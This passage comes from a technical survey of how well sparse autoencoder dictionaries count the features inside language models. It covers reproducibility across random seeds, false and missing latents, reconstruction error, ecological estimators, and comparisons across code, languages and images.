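
The errors can cancel. With 12 million working latents, f = 40% and c = 60%, F is also 12 million, even though 40% of the latents are wrong. Nobody has measured f or c for a large model, but several experiments give some idea of their size.

### Retraining from a different random seed

A sparse autoencoder starts training with random weights. If its latents are features of the model, a second run with different starting weights should find the same ones.

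In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two dictionaries of 32,768 latents on one layer of the small model Pythia-160M, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. An algorithm then matched the latents of the two dictionaries one-to-one to maximize their total similarity, once using the encoder weights and once using the decoder directions. Paulo and Belrose counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner in both matchings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

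Only 42% of the latents met this standard. In dictionaries of 131,072 latents for Llama 3 8B, 30% met it. After seven more runs on Pythia, about 35% of the latents in an average dictionary still had no counterpart in any of the other eight. That share was falling slowly, and the best-fitting curve levelled off above zero.

Many of the unshared latents were easy to describe. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.87 out of 1 for predicting where it was active. The latent paired with it in the other dictionary responded to characters inside longer words. An unshared latent could therefore be a real feature that is missing from the other dictionary.

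In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 dictionaries of 16,384 latents on one layer of GPT-2 to estimate how often each latent would reappear. On average, a latent had a match in about 75% of the other runs, but most latents reappeared in nearly every run or in almost none. They compared only decoder directions and used a smaller dictionary than Paulo and Belrose, which may explain some of the difference between the two studies' results.

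The unstable latents were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for the stable ones. Removing a set of stable latents damaged both the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The word "substring" appeared in the automatic descriptions of 39% of unstable latents and 11% of stable ones.

The geometry of the unstable latents suggests that they reflect real features. Their individual directions changed from run to run, but together they filled much the same lower-dimensional region of the activation space. Just as many pairs of axes can describe the same plane equally well, each run may find a different set of directions for the same region. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with artificial data whose true features lay in a low-dimensional region. The dictionaries found the right region but not the individual features.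 Deleting unstable latents from a count could therefore remove the only trace of features that do exist.

A small proof in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) takes this to an extreme. Suppose that activations vary in strength along a single direction v. A dictionary can rebuild them perfectly from two latents with the directions

d₁ = cos θ v + sin θ u and d₂ = cos θ v − sin θ u

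where u is perpendicular to v. Used in equal amounts, their sideways parts cancel. A second dictionary can do the same with another perpendicular direction in place of u. The cosine similarity between a latent from one dictionary and a latent from the other is then cos²θ, which is only 0.03 if θ is 80 degrees. A comparison would find four unrelated latents where there is one feature. Removing one latent from a pair leaves a squared error about eight times the size of the original signal, so a large effect on reconstruction doesn't prove that a latent is a feature either.

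### How training choices change the agreement

Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained dictionaries of 8,192 latents on the even smaller Pythia-70M, with three seeds for each setting. After a billion tokens, 64% of the latents had a match in both other runs when 64 were active at a time, compared with 56% when 128 were active and 3% when 256 were active. With 256 active, most latents had nearly or completely stopped activating, and only about 16% of the rest were stable.

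They also looked for signs of stability measurable in a single run. The best was crowding, the average similarity between a latent's direction and those of its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. Given one stable and one unstable latent, crowding identified the stable one 82% of the time, compared with 61% for activation frequency. Lim and colleagues had expected crowded latents to be less stable, since a crowded region seems to leave more freedom in choosing directions.

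Matched latents tended to be active on the same tokens, with a median correlation of 0.90, whereas the second-best matches had almost no correlation. This suggests that crowded latents don't match just because they have more chances to match something nearby. This matters for counting because deleting latents that lie close to others, an obvious way to clean up a dictionary, could remove some of the most reproducible ones.

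Agreement between dictionaries also takes much more training data than good reconstruction does. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B with a reference dictionary trained on 500 million tokens. Only 2% of latents had a strict match in the reference after training on 5 million tokens, rising to 29% after 50 million. Yet replacing the model's activations with reconstructions from the 5-million-token dictionaries preserved its predictions almost as well as using the reference dictionary did.

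Some of the disagreement between published dictionaries may therefore come from stopping training too early. Paulo and Belrose likewise found that longer training increased agreement, while wider dictionaries and more active latents reduced it. The fraction of features that dictionaries don't share depends heavily on these settings, so it can't be used directly as an estimate of f.

### Random directions as a baseline

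Shi and colleagues point out that the network may not use a latent even if it is easy to describe. Yet researchers often treat a latent as a feature if they can describe what it responds to.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested how well a dictionary can score when most of what it would normally learn stays random. They trained dictionaries of 73,728 latents on Gemma 2 2B in three restricted versions. The first kept the decoder's directions fixed at their random starting values, and the second did the same with the encoder's directions. The third let the decoder's directions move, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting value.

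The third version came close to full training. One such dictionary explained 79% of the variance, compared with 85% for full training. Another scored 0.88, compared with 0.90, in a test of whether descriptions of latents predict where they are active. The first version explained only 58% of the variance. But when Korznikov and colleagues used its single best latent to recognise a concept, such as the sentiment of a review or the programming language of some code, the accuracy was 70%, the same as with full training and above the 50% expected from guessing.

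The result is weaker evidence against trained latents than it first appears. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting value can have a similarity of 0.6 to a direction perpendicular to that value, whereas two random directions in this layer typically have a similarity of about 0.02. The third version's directions could therefore move a long way towards real features. In the first version, the directions were random, but the encoder still learned when to activate each latent, so a latent could respond to a real concept while writing a meaningless direction.

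Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the tests rather than a judgment on sparse autoencoders. Among tens of thousands of latents, some will track almost any concept by chance, so a high share of describable latents is poor evidence that f is low.

### Selecting latents with a controlled error rate

Knockoffs are a statistical method for limiting false discoveries when testing many candidates at once. In *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, Enkhbayar (2025) applied them to a dictionary of 32,768 latents for Pythia-70M. Enkhbayar took the 512 latents with the highest average activation on 4,096 sentences from film reviews and tested which ones carried information about whether a review was positive.

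For each latent, a program generated a knockoff, a fake variable with the same correlations as the real latent but no connection to the reviews' labels beyond them. Enkhbayar then trained a classifier on all 1,024 variables together. Each latent's score W was the size of its weight in the classifier minus the size of its knockoff's weight. A latent without relevant information should be as likely to lose to its knockoff as to beat it, so large negative scores give an estimate of how many large positive ones are due to luck. The method picks the lowest threshold t that satisfies

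(1 + number of latents with W ≤ −t) / (number with W ≥ t) ≤ 10%

This gave a threshold of 0.158, which 129 latents reached. At most 11 latents can have scored −0.158 or lower, because more would have pushed the ratio above 10%.

Enkhbayar concludes that about 25% of the latents carry genuine information about sentiment and that the other 75% are noise or spurious correlations. The conclusion about the other 75% doesn't follow, because a latent for dates or French text would probably fail the test even if it matched a real feature perfectly. The procedure also limits only false discoveries, so it may reject relevant latents. Even that limit is approximate here, because the program generated the knockoffs as if activations followed a normal distribution, while most latents are zero on most inputs.

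Knockoffs could still help with counting. If an experimenter repeated the test on many tasks, the latents selected at least once would form a minimum list of useful ones, provided the error control covered all the tasks together. The 25% from a single task is weak evidence about f.

### Too few active latents

Even a reproducible latent can be wrong. *Sparse but Wrong* used artificial activations with known features and varied L0, the average number of active latents.

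The simplest case had five features, each present 40% of the time, so an average input contained two. The first feature tended to occur together with each of the other four. A dictionary with L0 set to 2 learned all five correctly. With L0 at 1.8, the latents for the other four features each absorbed some of the first feature's direction, even though training had started from the correct solution. When the features tended not to occur together, the latents absorbed negative amounts instead. For example, a latent for French poetry might contain some "not Harry Potter".

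In a larger test with 50 features, about 11 of them present at a time, a dictionary trained with an L0 of 5 reached a squared error of 2.73, while the true directions gave 4.88 under the same limit. Training for reconstruction therefore favors an incorrect dictionary if the L0 limit is too low. A theorem in the paper shows that the correct dictionary isn't a local optimum when L0 is set below its true value.

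Setting L0 too high also produced mixtures but left many latents correct, whereas setting it too low affected every latent. Lowering L0 from too high a value to the right one during training worked well, but raising it from too low a value left many latents wrong.

Feature mixing makes the results on random seeds harder to interpret. Lim and colleagues found the highest agreement between seeds with the fewest active latents, where mixing should be worst. If the correlations in the data determine the best mixture, runs with different seeds may all learn the same wrong latents. Comparing seeds can reveal arbitrary choices but probably not this kind of systematic error.

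Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest a partial remedy, which is to choose the L0 at which the latents' directions overlap least on average. This gives an estimate of k without requiring the features to be known in advance. In their artificial data, the overlap was lowest at the correct L0. For Gemma 2 2B, the L0 chosen this way matched the one at which individual latents were best at recognising concepts.

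### Concepts without a latent

Missing features are harder to study, because the experimenter has to know what to look for. Templeton and colleagues started from information that Claude 3 Sonnet could recall when asked. It could list every London borough and name dozens of streets in many of them.

To check whether a concept had its own latent, researchers gave Claude a short prompt that named the concept and took the five most active latents at the last token. Claude described what each latent responded to, and a human judged whether the description singled out the concept. By this standard, only about 60% of London boroughs had a latent in the dictionary with 34 million latents. About 22 million of its latents were dead, so a lack of room did not cause the gaps.

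They then examined 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. For each concept, they estimated how often its name occurred in text like the dictionary's training data. The share of concepts with a latent rose in an S-shaped curve with the logarithm of frequency, from almost none of the very rare concepts to nearly all of the common ones.

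The point where this curve crosses 50% gives a frequency threshold for inclusion. In all three of their dictionaries, the threshold was slightly below one divided by the number of working latents:

| Latents | Working latents | Approximate threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1.0 million | once per million tokens |
| 4 million | 2.7 million | once per 2.7 million tokens |
| 34 million | 12 million | once per 12 million tokens |

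By this rule, a dictionary would need about a billion working latents to have a 50% chance of including one for a concept that occurs once per billion tokens.

The rule also helps estimate a in Michaud and colleagues' power law for feature frequencies, under which the threshold should fall as N^(−(1+a)). The number of working latents grew about 11-fold between the smallest and largest dictionaries, and the threshold fell by roughly the same factor. With a = 0.6, it should have fallen about 46-fold, so a seems to be close to zero, at least for nameable things such as cities and animals. If so, the features ranked between 10 million and 100 million would occur about as often in total as those ranked between 1 million and 10 million, and the list of features would have no natural cutoff.

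Counts of names are only a rough measure of how often a feature is active. A latent for a person may also respond to a description that doesn't name them, and a search for the element lead will also find the verb. Templeton and colleagues also couldn't tell whether the threshold came from the dictionary's training data or from Claude's, because the two were very similar.

A dictionary may represent a concept through a combination of latents even if it has no single latent for that concept. For example, a latent for "large non-capital city" and another for "in New York state" together identify New York City. Claude itself might represent some boroughs through such combinations, in which case a correct dictionary would have no dedicated latents for them. The 60% is best understood as the share of boroughs with a dedicated latent, which could be lower than the share of the relevant features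 that the dictionary covers.

Artificial data removes this ambiguity. Korznikov and colleagues placed 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time and some features thousands of times more common than others. They gave each dictionary the correct L0 and exactly as many latents as there were features. TopK recovered 43% of the features, and three other types recovered 7% to 9%. All four missed nearly all the rare features, yet each explained 71% of the variance. Counting latents would have given the correct number of features, even though at least 57% of the latents in each dictionary, and over 90% in three of the four types, were false or duplicates.

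Dead latents do not reliably indicate that a dictionary has more latents than it needs. In *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Chaudhry, Yano and Monod (2026) generated data from 1,024 directions in 256 dimensions. Few latents died when the directions were independent, but when the directions shared a strong common component, a TopK dictionary lost more than 95% of its latents at typical settings. Counting the surviving latents would then have underestimated the number of directions by a factor of at least 20. None of the dictionaries used the usual methods for reviving dead latents, so the effect may be smaller in practice.

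### What the reconstruction error contains

Tests that use a list of concepts miss features that nobody thought to list. The reconstruction error should contain traces of all missing features, including unlisted ones, but it also contains other things.

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, assumed that a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction error has three components. The first consists of features that the dictionary has not learned. The second is dense material, such as noise, that no short list of latents can describe. The third is error that the autoencoder introduces by activating the wrong latents or giving them the wrong values.

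They tried to separate these with a linear regression. For about 247,000 activations h from a layer of Gemma 2 9B, they computed the error e = h − ĥ. They fitted a matrix B on 150,000 of these activations to bring Bh as close as possible to e, then measured how much of the variance of e Bh explained on the rest. Bh is the linear part of the error, and e − Bh is the nonlinear part.

The idea is that a linear map can pick out a missing feature whose direction is roughly perpendicular to those of the features already found. Mistakes in choosing latents depend on the activation in a more complicated way, so they should end up mostly in the nonlinear part.

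The linear part accounted for 30% to 72% of the error, depending on the dictionary. A separate regression predicted the squared length of the error, explaining 86% to 95% of its variance. Wider dictionaries had a smaller linear part, but at a fixed sparsity the nonlinear part stayed almost constant as a share of the activations' total variance, so widening seems to reduce only the linear part. A better method of choosing latents reduced the total error by only 3% to 5% and barely changed the nonlinear part.

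If the linear part contains more undiscovered features, a new sparse autoencoder should learn it more easily than the nonlinear part. Engels and colleagues trained one on each part. The autoencoder trained on the linear part left 54% of the variance unexplained, compared with 59% for the nonlinear part, and its latents scored about five percentage points higher on interpretability. Both differences are in the expected direction but small. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) reports that specialised dictionaries leave less linearly predictable error on medical text than general ones do.

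The split between linear and nonlinear error can't be taken as a measure of missing features. Suppose a layer contains random noise confined to a few directions that no feature uses. A linear map can predict this noise perfectly from the layer's activations, so the error is entirely linear even though no feature is missing.

Suppose that the error consists only of missing features, which account for 25% of the variance and, like the features already found, spread evenly over all the dimensions. The best linear prediction of the error is then 0.25h. This explains only 25% of the error, so the other 75% would count as nonlinear. Engels and colleagues recognise this possibility and treat the nonlinear part as an upper limit on the error that the autoencoder introduces.

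The reconstructions in this study were about 10% shorter than the original activations, which could also explain some of the linear part. If this explained all of it, the predicted error would have a cosine similarity of 1 with the activation, but the actual similarity was about 0.5.

Even a perfect measurement of the variance due to missing features would not show how many there are. If all features are equally strong when active, one that is active on 1% of tokens contributes as much variance as 10,000 features that are each active on one token in a million.

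The reconstruction error clearly reduces the model's performance. With Gao and colleagues' reconstructions in place of its own activations, GPT-4 performed only as well as a model trained with a tenth of the compute. Language models improve slowly with compute, so a modest loss of accuracy can correspond to a large difference in training compute, and the result does not mean that 90% of GPT-4's features were missing.

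We also can't attribute the whole loss to missing features. When Engels and colleagues added either the linear or the nonlinear part of the error back to Gemma's reconstructions, the model's predictions recovered roughly in proportion to that part's size. Errors that the autoencoder introduces probably caused some of GPT-4's loss too. Engels and colleagues also describe a dispute over whether reconstruction errors are unusually harmful. An early study found that they damaged predictions more than random changes of the same size, but in later work the difference disappeared when the random changes pointed from one real activation towards another.

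### How far the errors can move an estimate

False latents make a count of latents too high as an estimate of the number of features, and missing features make it too low. Paulo and Belrose's figures allow a rough calculation of both effects by mark and recapture, a method for estimating the number of fish in a lake. Biologists mark and release one catch, then check what share of a second catch is marked. The latents learned from two random seeds can serve as the two catches.

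If every latent is real and a second run finds 42% of the first run's latents, then each run presumably finds about 42% of all features. At the other extreme, only the shared latents are real and no features are missing.

| Model | Dictionary width | Only shared latents are real | All latents are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 32,768 | 13,800 | 78,000 |
| Llama 3 8B | 131,072 | 39,000 | 437,000 |

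The same experiment is compatible with counts that differ by a factor of about 6 for Pythia and 11 for Llama.

The upper estimate of 78,000 features for Pythia also fails a simple check. If every feature were equally easy to find, only about 1% of a dictionary's latents would still be unmatched after eight more runs, but 35% were. Nine dictionaries with that many unmatched latents contain about 103,000 directions that occur only once, which is already more than 78,000. Either rare features are much harder to find than common ones, which would make the estimate too low, or many of the unmatched latents are arbitrary, which would make it too high, and probably both are true.

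The formula F = N(1 − f)/c gives a rough idea of which error matters more for Claude. The table below starts from 12 million working latents. The false shares of 35% and 70% come from the Pythia and Llama experiments, so they are only illustrations. The last column uses Templeton and colleagues' rule that a dictionary would need about a billion working latents to include concepts as rare as one per billion tokens.

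| False latents | Nothing missing | 60% coverage, as for boroughs | Down to once per billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 12 million | 20 million | 1 billion |
| 35% | 7.8 million | 13 million | 650 million |
| 70% | 3.6 million | 6 million | 300 million |

Missing features can lower the estimate by a factor of more than 80, while false latents can raise it by a factor of about 3. The number of working latents is therefore probably too low, unless the count includes only features above a fairly high frequency. The main exception would be a dictionary that uses most of its latents to represent a few feature manifolds. In one simulation by Michaud and colleagues, a single manifold took up 97% of the latents, and the dictionary's width overstated the number of features found by a factor of more than 30.

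A dictionary probably also omits more features from some domains than from others. Suppose that half of its training text is news and 1% is chemistry. If a concept must occur at least once per 12 million tokens overall to be included, a concept found only in news must occur once per 6 million tokens of news, while one found only in chemistry must occur once per 120,000 tokens of chemistry. Chemistry would appear to have fewer features than news even if both required the same number.

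## What comparisons of code, mathematics, languages and images show

To compare domains fairly, an experimenter has to remove the advantage that common subjects get from a general training mixture. One way is to train a single dictionary on one layer of one model, using the same number of tokens from each domain. The experimenter could then record which latents each domain activates in fresh samples of equal size.

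The other way is to train a separate dictionary for each domain, with the same width, sparsity and amount of training. Each domain then has N latents to itself, so the domains are compared by how well each dictionary reconstructs its own domain and how many of its latents have matches in the others. Lim and colleagues found that the share of latents that reappear under new seeds follows an S-shaped curve as training tokens increase. Without equal training, a domain with little text could therefore appear to have unstable features only because its dictionary is at an earlier point on the curve.

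No published experiment seems to apply either design in full to code, mathematics, prose and images. The existing comparisons are partial, and most come from studies of other questions.

### Three ways to count the latents a domain uses

The simplest measure is the number of latents that fire at least once on a sample from the domain. *Less is Enough* (2026) uses this count, restricted to latents relevant to a task, to measure how much of the task a training set covers.

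The number of latents that fire can be an almost meaningless measure of how many features a domain requires. *Understanding, Predicting, and Steering LLM Behavior via Representational Effective Theory* (2026) applied a dictionary of 131,072 latents for OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B to 83.5 million tokens of mathematics problems and solutions. About 129,800 latents (99.0%) fired at least once, but the dictionary seems to have been trained on the same text, so a wider one would probably have given a higher number. *Post-Hoc Sparse Coding of Latent Communication Between Vision-Language Model Agents* (2026) describes a dictionary for messages that agents exchange as activations instead of words, and only 50 of its 4,096 latents ever fired. The paper cautions against treating 50 as the size of the agents' vocabulary, because repetitive inputs or failed training could produce the same result.

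A second measure is the curve of this count against sample size. If latent i fires on a share pᵢ of tokens, and tokens are independent, the expected number of latents seen after M tokens is the sum over all latents of

1 − (1 − pᵢ)^M

Suppose one domain uses 5,000 latents that each fire once per 10,000 tokens, and another uses 20,000 latents that each fire once per million. After 100,000 tokens, an experimenter would have seen all 5,000 latents of the first domain but only about 1,900 of the second. After a million tokens, the experimenter would have seen about 12,600 of the second domain's latents, more than the first domain's total. A comparison at a single sample size can therefore rank the domains in the wrong order.

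In practice, the number of distinct latents used can keep rising over a very large sample. Gao and colleagues found that latents' frequencies are roughly bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale, so some latents are far rarer than others. The typical frequency also fell as dictionaries widened, so a wider dictionary needs a larger sample. *Calibrating Lightweight Sparse Autoencoder Feature Steering* (2025) plots this count against the number of prompts for five dictionaries. Several dictionaries for a model's first layer had used more than 99% of their latents after roughly 8,000 to 16,000 prompts, while those for deeper layers had used fewer. A curve that flattens just below the dictionary's width does so because few unused latents remain, and the domain may have many more features.

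The third measure takes account of how much each latent is used. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, define pᵢ as latent i's share of the total activation of all latents over the sample. The entropy of these shares, and the effective number of features, are

H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + … + p_N ln p_N), effective number = exp(H)

If a domain used m latents equally, the effective number would be exactly m. Uneven use lowers it.

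For example, suppose two domains each activate 1,000 latents. In one domain, every latent has the same share, 0.001, so the effective number is 1,000. In the other, ten latents account for 90% of the activation, with a share of 0.09 each, and the remaining 990 account for the other 10% in equal shares. Then H = −0.9 ln 0.09 − 0.1 ln(0.1/990) = 2.17 + 0.92 = 3.09, so the effective number is 22.

In one early layer of Pythia-70M, Bereska and colleagues found that 21,000 latents fired but that the effective number was 5,600. A figure caption in the same paper gives a peak of 10,000. The effective number is more practical than the raw count because it levelled off after about 20,000 samples. In toy models, it had a correlation of 0.94 with the reference value. In a small network trained on logic puzzles, it stopped rising as the dictionary widened if the sparsity penalty was strong enough, but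 kept growing if the penalty was weak.

The effective number converges quickly because rare latents barely affect it. If the first domain in the example gained 1,000 latents that together made up 1% of its activation, its effective number would rise only from 1,000 to 1,058, even though it would use twice as many latents. The measure is therefore useful for estimating how concentrated a domain is, but not how many features it has in total. Bereska and colleagues recommend it for comparisons under identical settings, not as an absolute count. They did not compare domains of text.

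Ecologists have a method for the rare end of the list. When a survey of insects is incomplete, the number of species seen only once or twice gives an idea of how many the survey missed. The Chao1 estimator goes back to a 1984 paper by Anne Chao, which *Convergence of Chao Unseen Species Estimator* (2020) cites. If f₁ species appeared exactly once and f₂ exactly twice, it puts the number of unseen species at

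f₁²/(2f₂)

*The Rest is Silence* (2025) applies the estimator to music and explains that it gives a minimum, whatever the distribution of frequencies. There appears to be no published application to sparse autoencoders, so these numbers are only illustrative. Suppose that samples of code and fiction each activate 8,000 latents. In the code, 1,000 latents fire in exactly one document and 500 in exactly two, so an estimated minimum of 1,000 more would fire in a larger sample. In the fiction, the figures are 2,400 and 800, and the estimated minimum is 3,600 more. Fiction would then use at least 11,600 latents and code at least 9,000, although the raw counts were equal. Counting documents is better than counting tokens here because a latent that fires once in a document often fires there again. The method can't detect features for which the dictionary has no latent.

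### Code and ordinary text

The closest thing to a fair comparison is a by-product of research on automatic descriptions of latents. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) took 10,000 passages of 32 tokens from each of the Pile, cleaned web text (C4), Wikipedia and GitHub code. For Pythia-160M and for Apertus-8B, a newer multilingual model, they randomly sampled latents from a dictionary and counted how many exceeded a set activation level at least once.

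| Model | Latents sampled | Pile | Web text | Wikipedia | Code | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 300 | 258 | 236 | 215 | 223 | 190 |
| Apertus-8B | 2,000 | 244 | 244 | 234 | 221 | 189 |

Code activated slightly more latents than Wikipedia in Pythia and slightly fewer in Apertus. The Pythia counts scale up to about 12,200 latents for code and 11,700 for Wikipedia across the full dictionary of 16,384, a small enough difference to be due to chance. The Pile activated the most latents in Pythia, which is unsurprising because it contains both code and Wikipedia articles and both dictionaries were trained on it.

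In each model, about 85% of the latents that fired on code also fired on all three other collections. When van der Ben and colleagues required ten active passages in every collection instead of one, the share rose to 91% in Pythia and 100% in Apertus. This suggests that most of the common latents a model uses for code are not specific to code.

The sample is too small to say the same of rare latents. It has 320,000 tokens per collection, so a latent that fires on one token in a million has only a 27% chance of appearing. The collections also overlap, because programmers write comments in English and web pages quote code. Passages of 32 tokens are too short to show features that depend on distant context, such as whether an earlier part of the file defined a variable, and these features may matter more for code than for an encyclopaedia. The collections did not include mathematics.

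*From Token Lists to Graph Motifs* (2026) covers more kinds of text, 13 in all, with one dictionary for GPT-2. They include Python, JavaScript, mathematical expressions, web addresses and short passages in four languages besides English. But a program generated all 79,000 tokens from templates, so the number of latents each kind activates would depend on how varied its templates are. The paper leaves behaviour on natural text an open question.

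### Latents specific to code and mathematics

Some latents clearly belong to one domain. *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs* (2025) lists some that respond to the opening brace of a function body or to symbols inside LaTeX formulas. In Claude 3 Sonnet, Templeton and colleagues found a latent that responded to errors in Python, C and Scheme but not to misspellings in English prose. A feature like this covers several programming languages, so the number of features code requires need not grow in proportion to the number of languages.

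Latents for what makes a domain difficult are harder to find. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) examines the latents of Gemma 3 4B that are most associated with written reasoning. Individual words or short stretches of context explained the vast majority of them, and the paper identifies no genuine reasoning features under any of its three ranking methods. A list of latents that are more active on mathematics than on news could likewise consist mostly of mathematical vocabulary. It would give a reasonable count of some features that mathematics requires, but would omit any reasoning feature that the model also uses outside mathematics.

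Descriptions don't reliably show which latents are specific to a domain either. If a latent's description predicts its activity on Wikipedia but not on code, the latent may do something different in code. But Van der Ben and colleagues point out that these prediction scores also changed greatly between the Pile and C4, which are both general text. In one test, the ten best-described latents on the Pile and the ten best-described on C4 overlapped less than two random selections would. Much of the apparent specialisation must therefore be noise from the choice of passages.

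### How much human languages share

Comparing translations is cleaner than comparing code with prose, because the meaning can stay fixed while the language changes. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026) used 300 sentences in English, Russian and Serbian. Serbian is especially useful because people write it in both the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets, and converting between them loses nothing.

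Karne recorded which latents were active at the last token of each sentence in every layer of Gemma 3 27B. The dictionaries had 16,384 latents and an L0 between 10 and 20. Karne measured overlap as the number of latents active for both sentences divided by the number active for either. The last column of the table converts the average overlap into a number of shared latents, assuming each sentence activates 15.

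| Sentences compared | Average overlap | Shared latents out of 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Serbian in its two alphabets | 0.73 | 13 |
| English and an English paraphrase | 0.63 | 12 |
| Serbian and Russian, both in Cyrillic | 0.50 | 10 |
| English and a Russian paraphrase | 0.39 | 8 |
| English and an unrelated Russian sentence | 0.13 | 3 |

Although an English sentence and a Russian paraphrase have no words or letters in common, more than half of their latents are the same in the lower-middle layers, where the overlap peaked at 0.57. Karne found a similar pattern in smaller Gemma models and in Llama 3.1 8B. These results suggest that a multilingual model mostly reuses features across languages instead of representing an idea such as rain separately for each one.

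The per-sentence overlap probably exceeds the share of all latents that two languages have in common. Any one sentence mostly activates frequent latents, so rare ones, which might be more specific to a language, hardly affect the average. Even among the latents that Karne selected for responding to both English and Russian, those described by meaning failed to fire on the Serbian version of a sentence up to four times as often as on an English paraphrase. They also failed up to 1.35 times as often in Cyrillic as in Latin script. A feature count for Serbian from a dictionary trained mostly on English could therefore be too low even if the model represents the same ideas in both languages.

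Script seems to matter more when it is unusual for the language. As Karne recounts, *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026) found that spelling a language in Latin letters instead of its own script activates a largely different set of latents. Models are rarely trained on such text, whereas both Serbian alphabets are in everyday use. So the number of latents a language activates may partly reflect how familiar its written form is.

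Several papers count latents specific to one language, but their definitions exclude latents for most of the vocabulary. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) counts only latents active on more than 10% of a language's tokens. *LangFIR* (2026) looks for latents active in nearly every sentence of a language, and its count levels off after about 100 sentences. A latent that fires in most sentences is bound to appear in the first few, so this plateau does not mean that 100 sentences reveal the features a language requires. Both definitions would exclude latents for a rare verb or a local proverb.

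Latents that several languages share need similarly careful interpretation. *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) examines latents active in at least four of six languages just before a model gives the answer to a problem. Many respond to the full stop or colon before the answer, to the word "is" and its equivalents, or to the start of a step. Because every answer is a number, the text at that point is similar in all six languages. The shared latents may therefore represent the layout of a solution more than its mathematics.

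Larger models also seem to share more features between languages. Anthropic reported in 2025 that Claude 3.5 Haiku shared more than twice the proportion of its features between languages that a smaller model did. If this holds generally, the number of extra features needed to represent another language will depend on the model as well as the language.

### Dictionaries trained on different collections

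Peng, Kleinberg and Garg used the second design, with a separate dictionary for each collection, in their work on atomic features. They divided the texts for their two embedding models into datasets built from Wikipedia and datasets built from other sources, and separately divided the datasets at random into two groups. They trained a dictionary of 16,384 latents, always with 64 active, on each of the four parts and on the full collection, and matched the directions the same way as across widths.

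Between 26% and 59% of directions matched, depending on the pair of collections. The paper's theory predicts that features common in both collections will appear in both dictionaries, and latents that were frequent in both were more likely to match. Matching latents by when they were active instead of by direction gave a range of 22% to 61%.

For comparison, they found the principal components of each collection, which are the perpendicular directions along which its embeddings vary most. At most 15% of these matched between collections, and the median was 1%, so not every method finds similar directions in data this similar. But this baseline is rather easy to beat, because when several principal components have nearly equal variance, a slight change in the data can rotate them freely within the space they span. The individual directions may then fail to match even if the space is the same.

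A better reference point is the Gemini dictionary of 32,768 latents, which kept 54.5% of its directions when retrained with a new seed. The widths differ, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but the best-matched collections seem to agree about as well as two runs on one collection. If so, differences in the data explain little of their disagreement, though they could explain more for the pair at 26%.

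These results do not compare code with prose. Knowing whether a dataset derives from Wikipedia does not tell us much about its subject, and the five collections overlap because the full collection contains the other four. The same method would also work on collections chosen by domain, with a retrained dictionary for each one as a reference.

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg also matched features between the two embedding models, this time by comparing when they were active. Each of the widest dictionaries had 131,072 latents, of which about 11,000 matched at a correlation of 0.7 and 27,000 at 0.5. The matches included comments in source code and half-angle identities in trigonometry. Features that recur in separately built models are good candidates for those a domain requires of any model, but only 8% to 21% of the latents matched, which is too few to serve as a full list.

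Scientific fields provide a narrower test. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* compares dictionaries for embeddings of abstracts in astronomy and in machine learning. With 16 active latents, the reconstruction error at width N was

astronomy: 0.61 N^(−0.12), machine learning: 0.67 N^(−0.13)

At 1,000 latents, these formulas give errors of 26.6% and 27.3%. At about 12,000 latents, both give 20%. Halving the error would take roughly 320 times as many latents in astronomy and 210 times as many in machine learning, but rounding the exponents to two decimal places could account for much of that difference. The two fields appear to be about equally hard to compress into a dictionary. A related workshop paper, *Sparse autoencoders for dense text embeddings reveal hierarchical feature sub-structure*, also reports features common to different domains.

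Because each embedding covers a whole abstract, the features in these dictionaries mostly represent topics and styles. Two fields might look alike at this level and still require very different numbers of features to predict their equations word by word. Researchers have also trained specialised dictionaries on medical text, but these show what a domain gains from having its own dictionary, not how many features it requires.

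### Images

Models that handle both text and images use some of the same features for both. Templeton and colleagues trained their dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet only on text, but a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge also responded to photographs of it. In the Gemini embedding model, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg found latents for colours that responded to colour codes, words and images. Images therefore add fewer features to such a model than it uses to represent them, but these examples do not show how many fewer.

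*Into the Rabbit Hull* (Thomas Fel and colleagues, 2025) describes a dictionary of 32,000 latents for DINOv2, a Meta model trained only on images. Different tasks drew on different latents. Classifying objects relied partly on latents that are active everywhere in a picture except on the object, outlining objects relied on latents for edges, and estimating depth relied on latents for several kinds of visual cue. The number of features that images require therefore probably depends on whether the model has to name what is in a picture or also reconstruct its layout.

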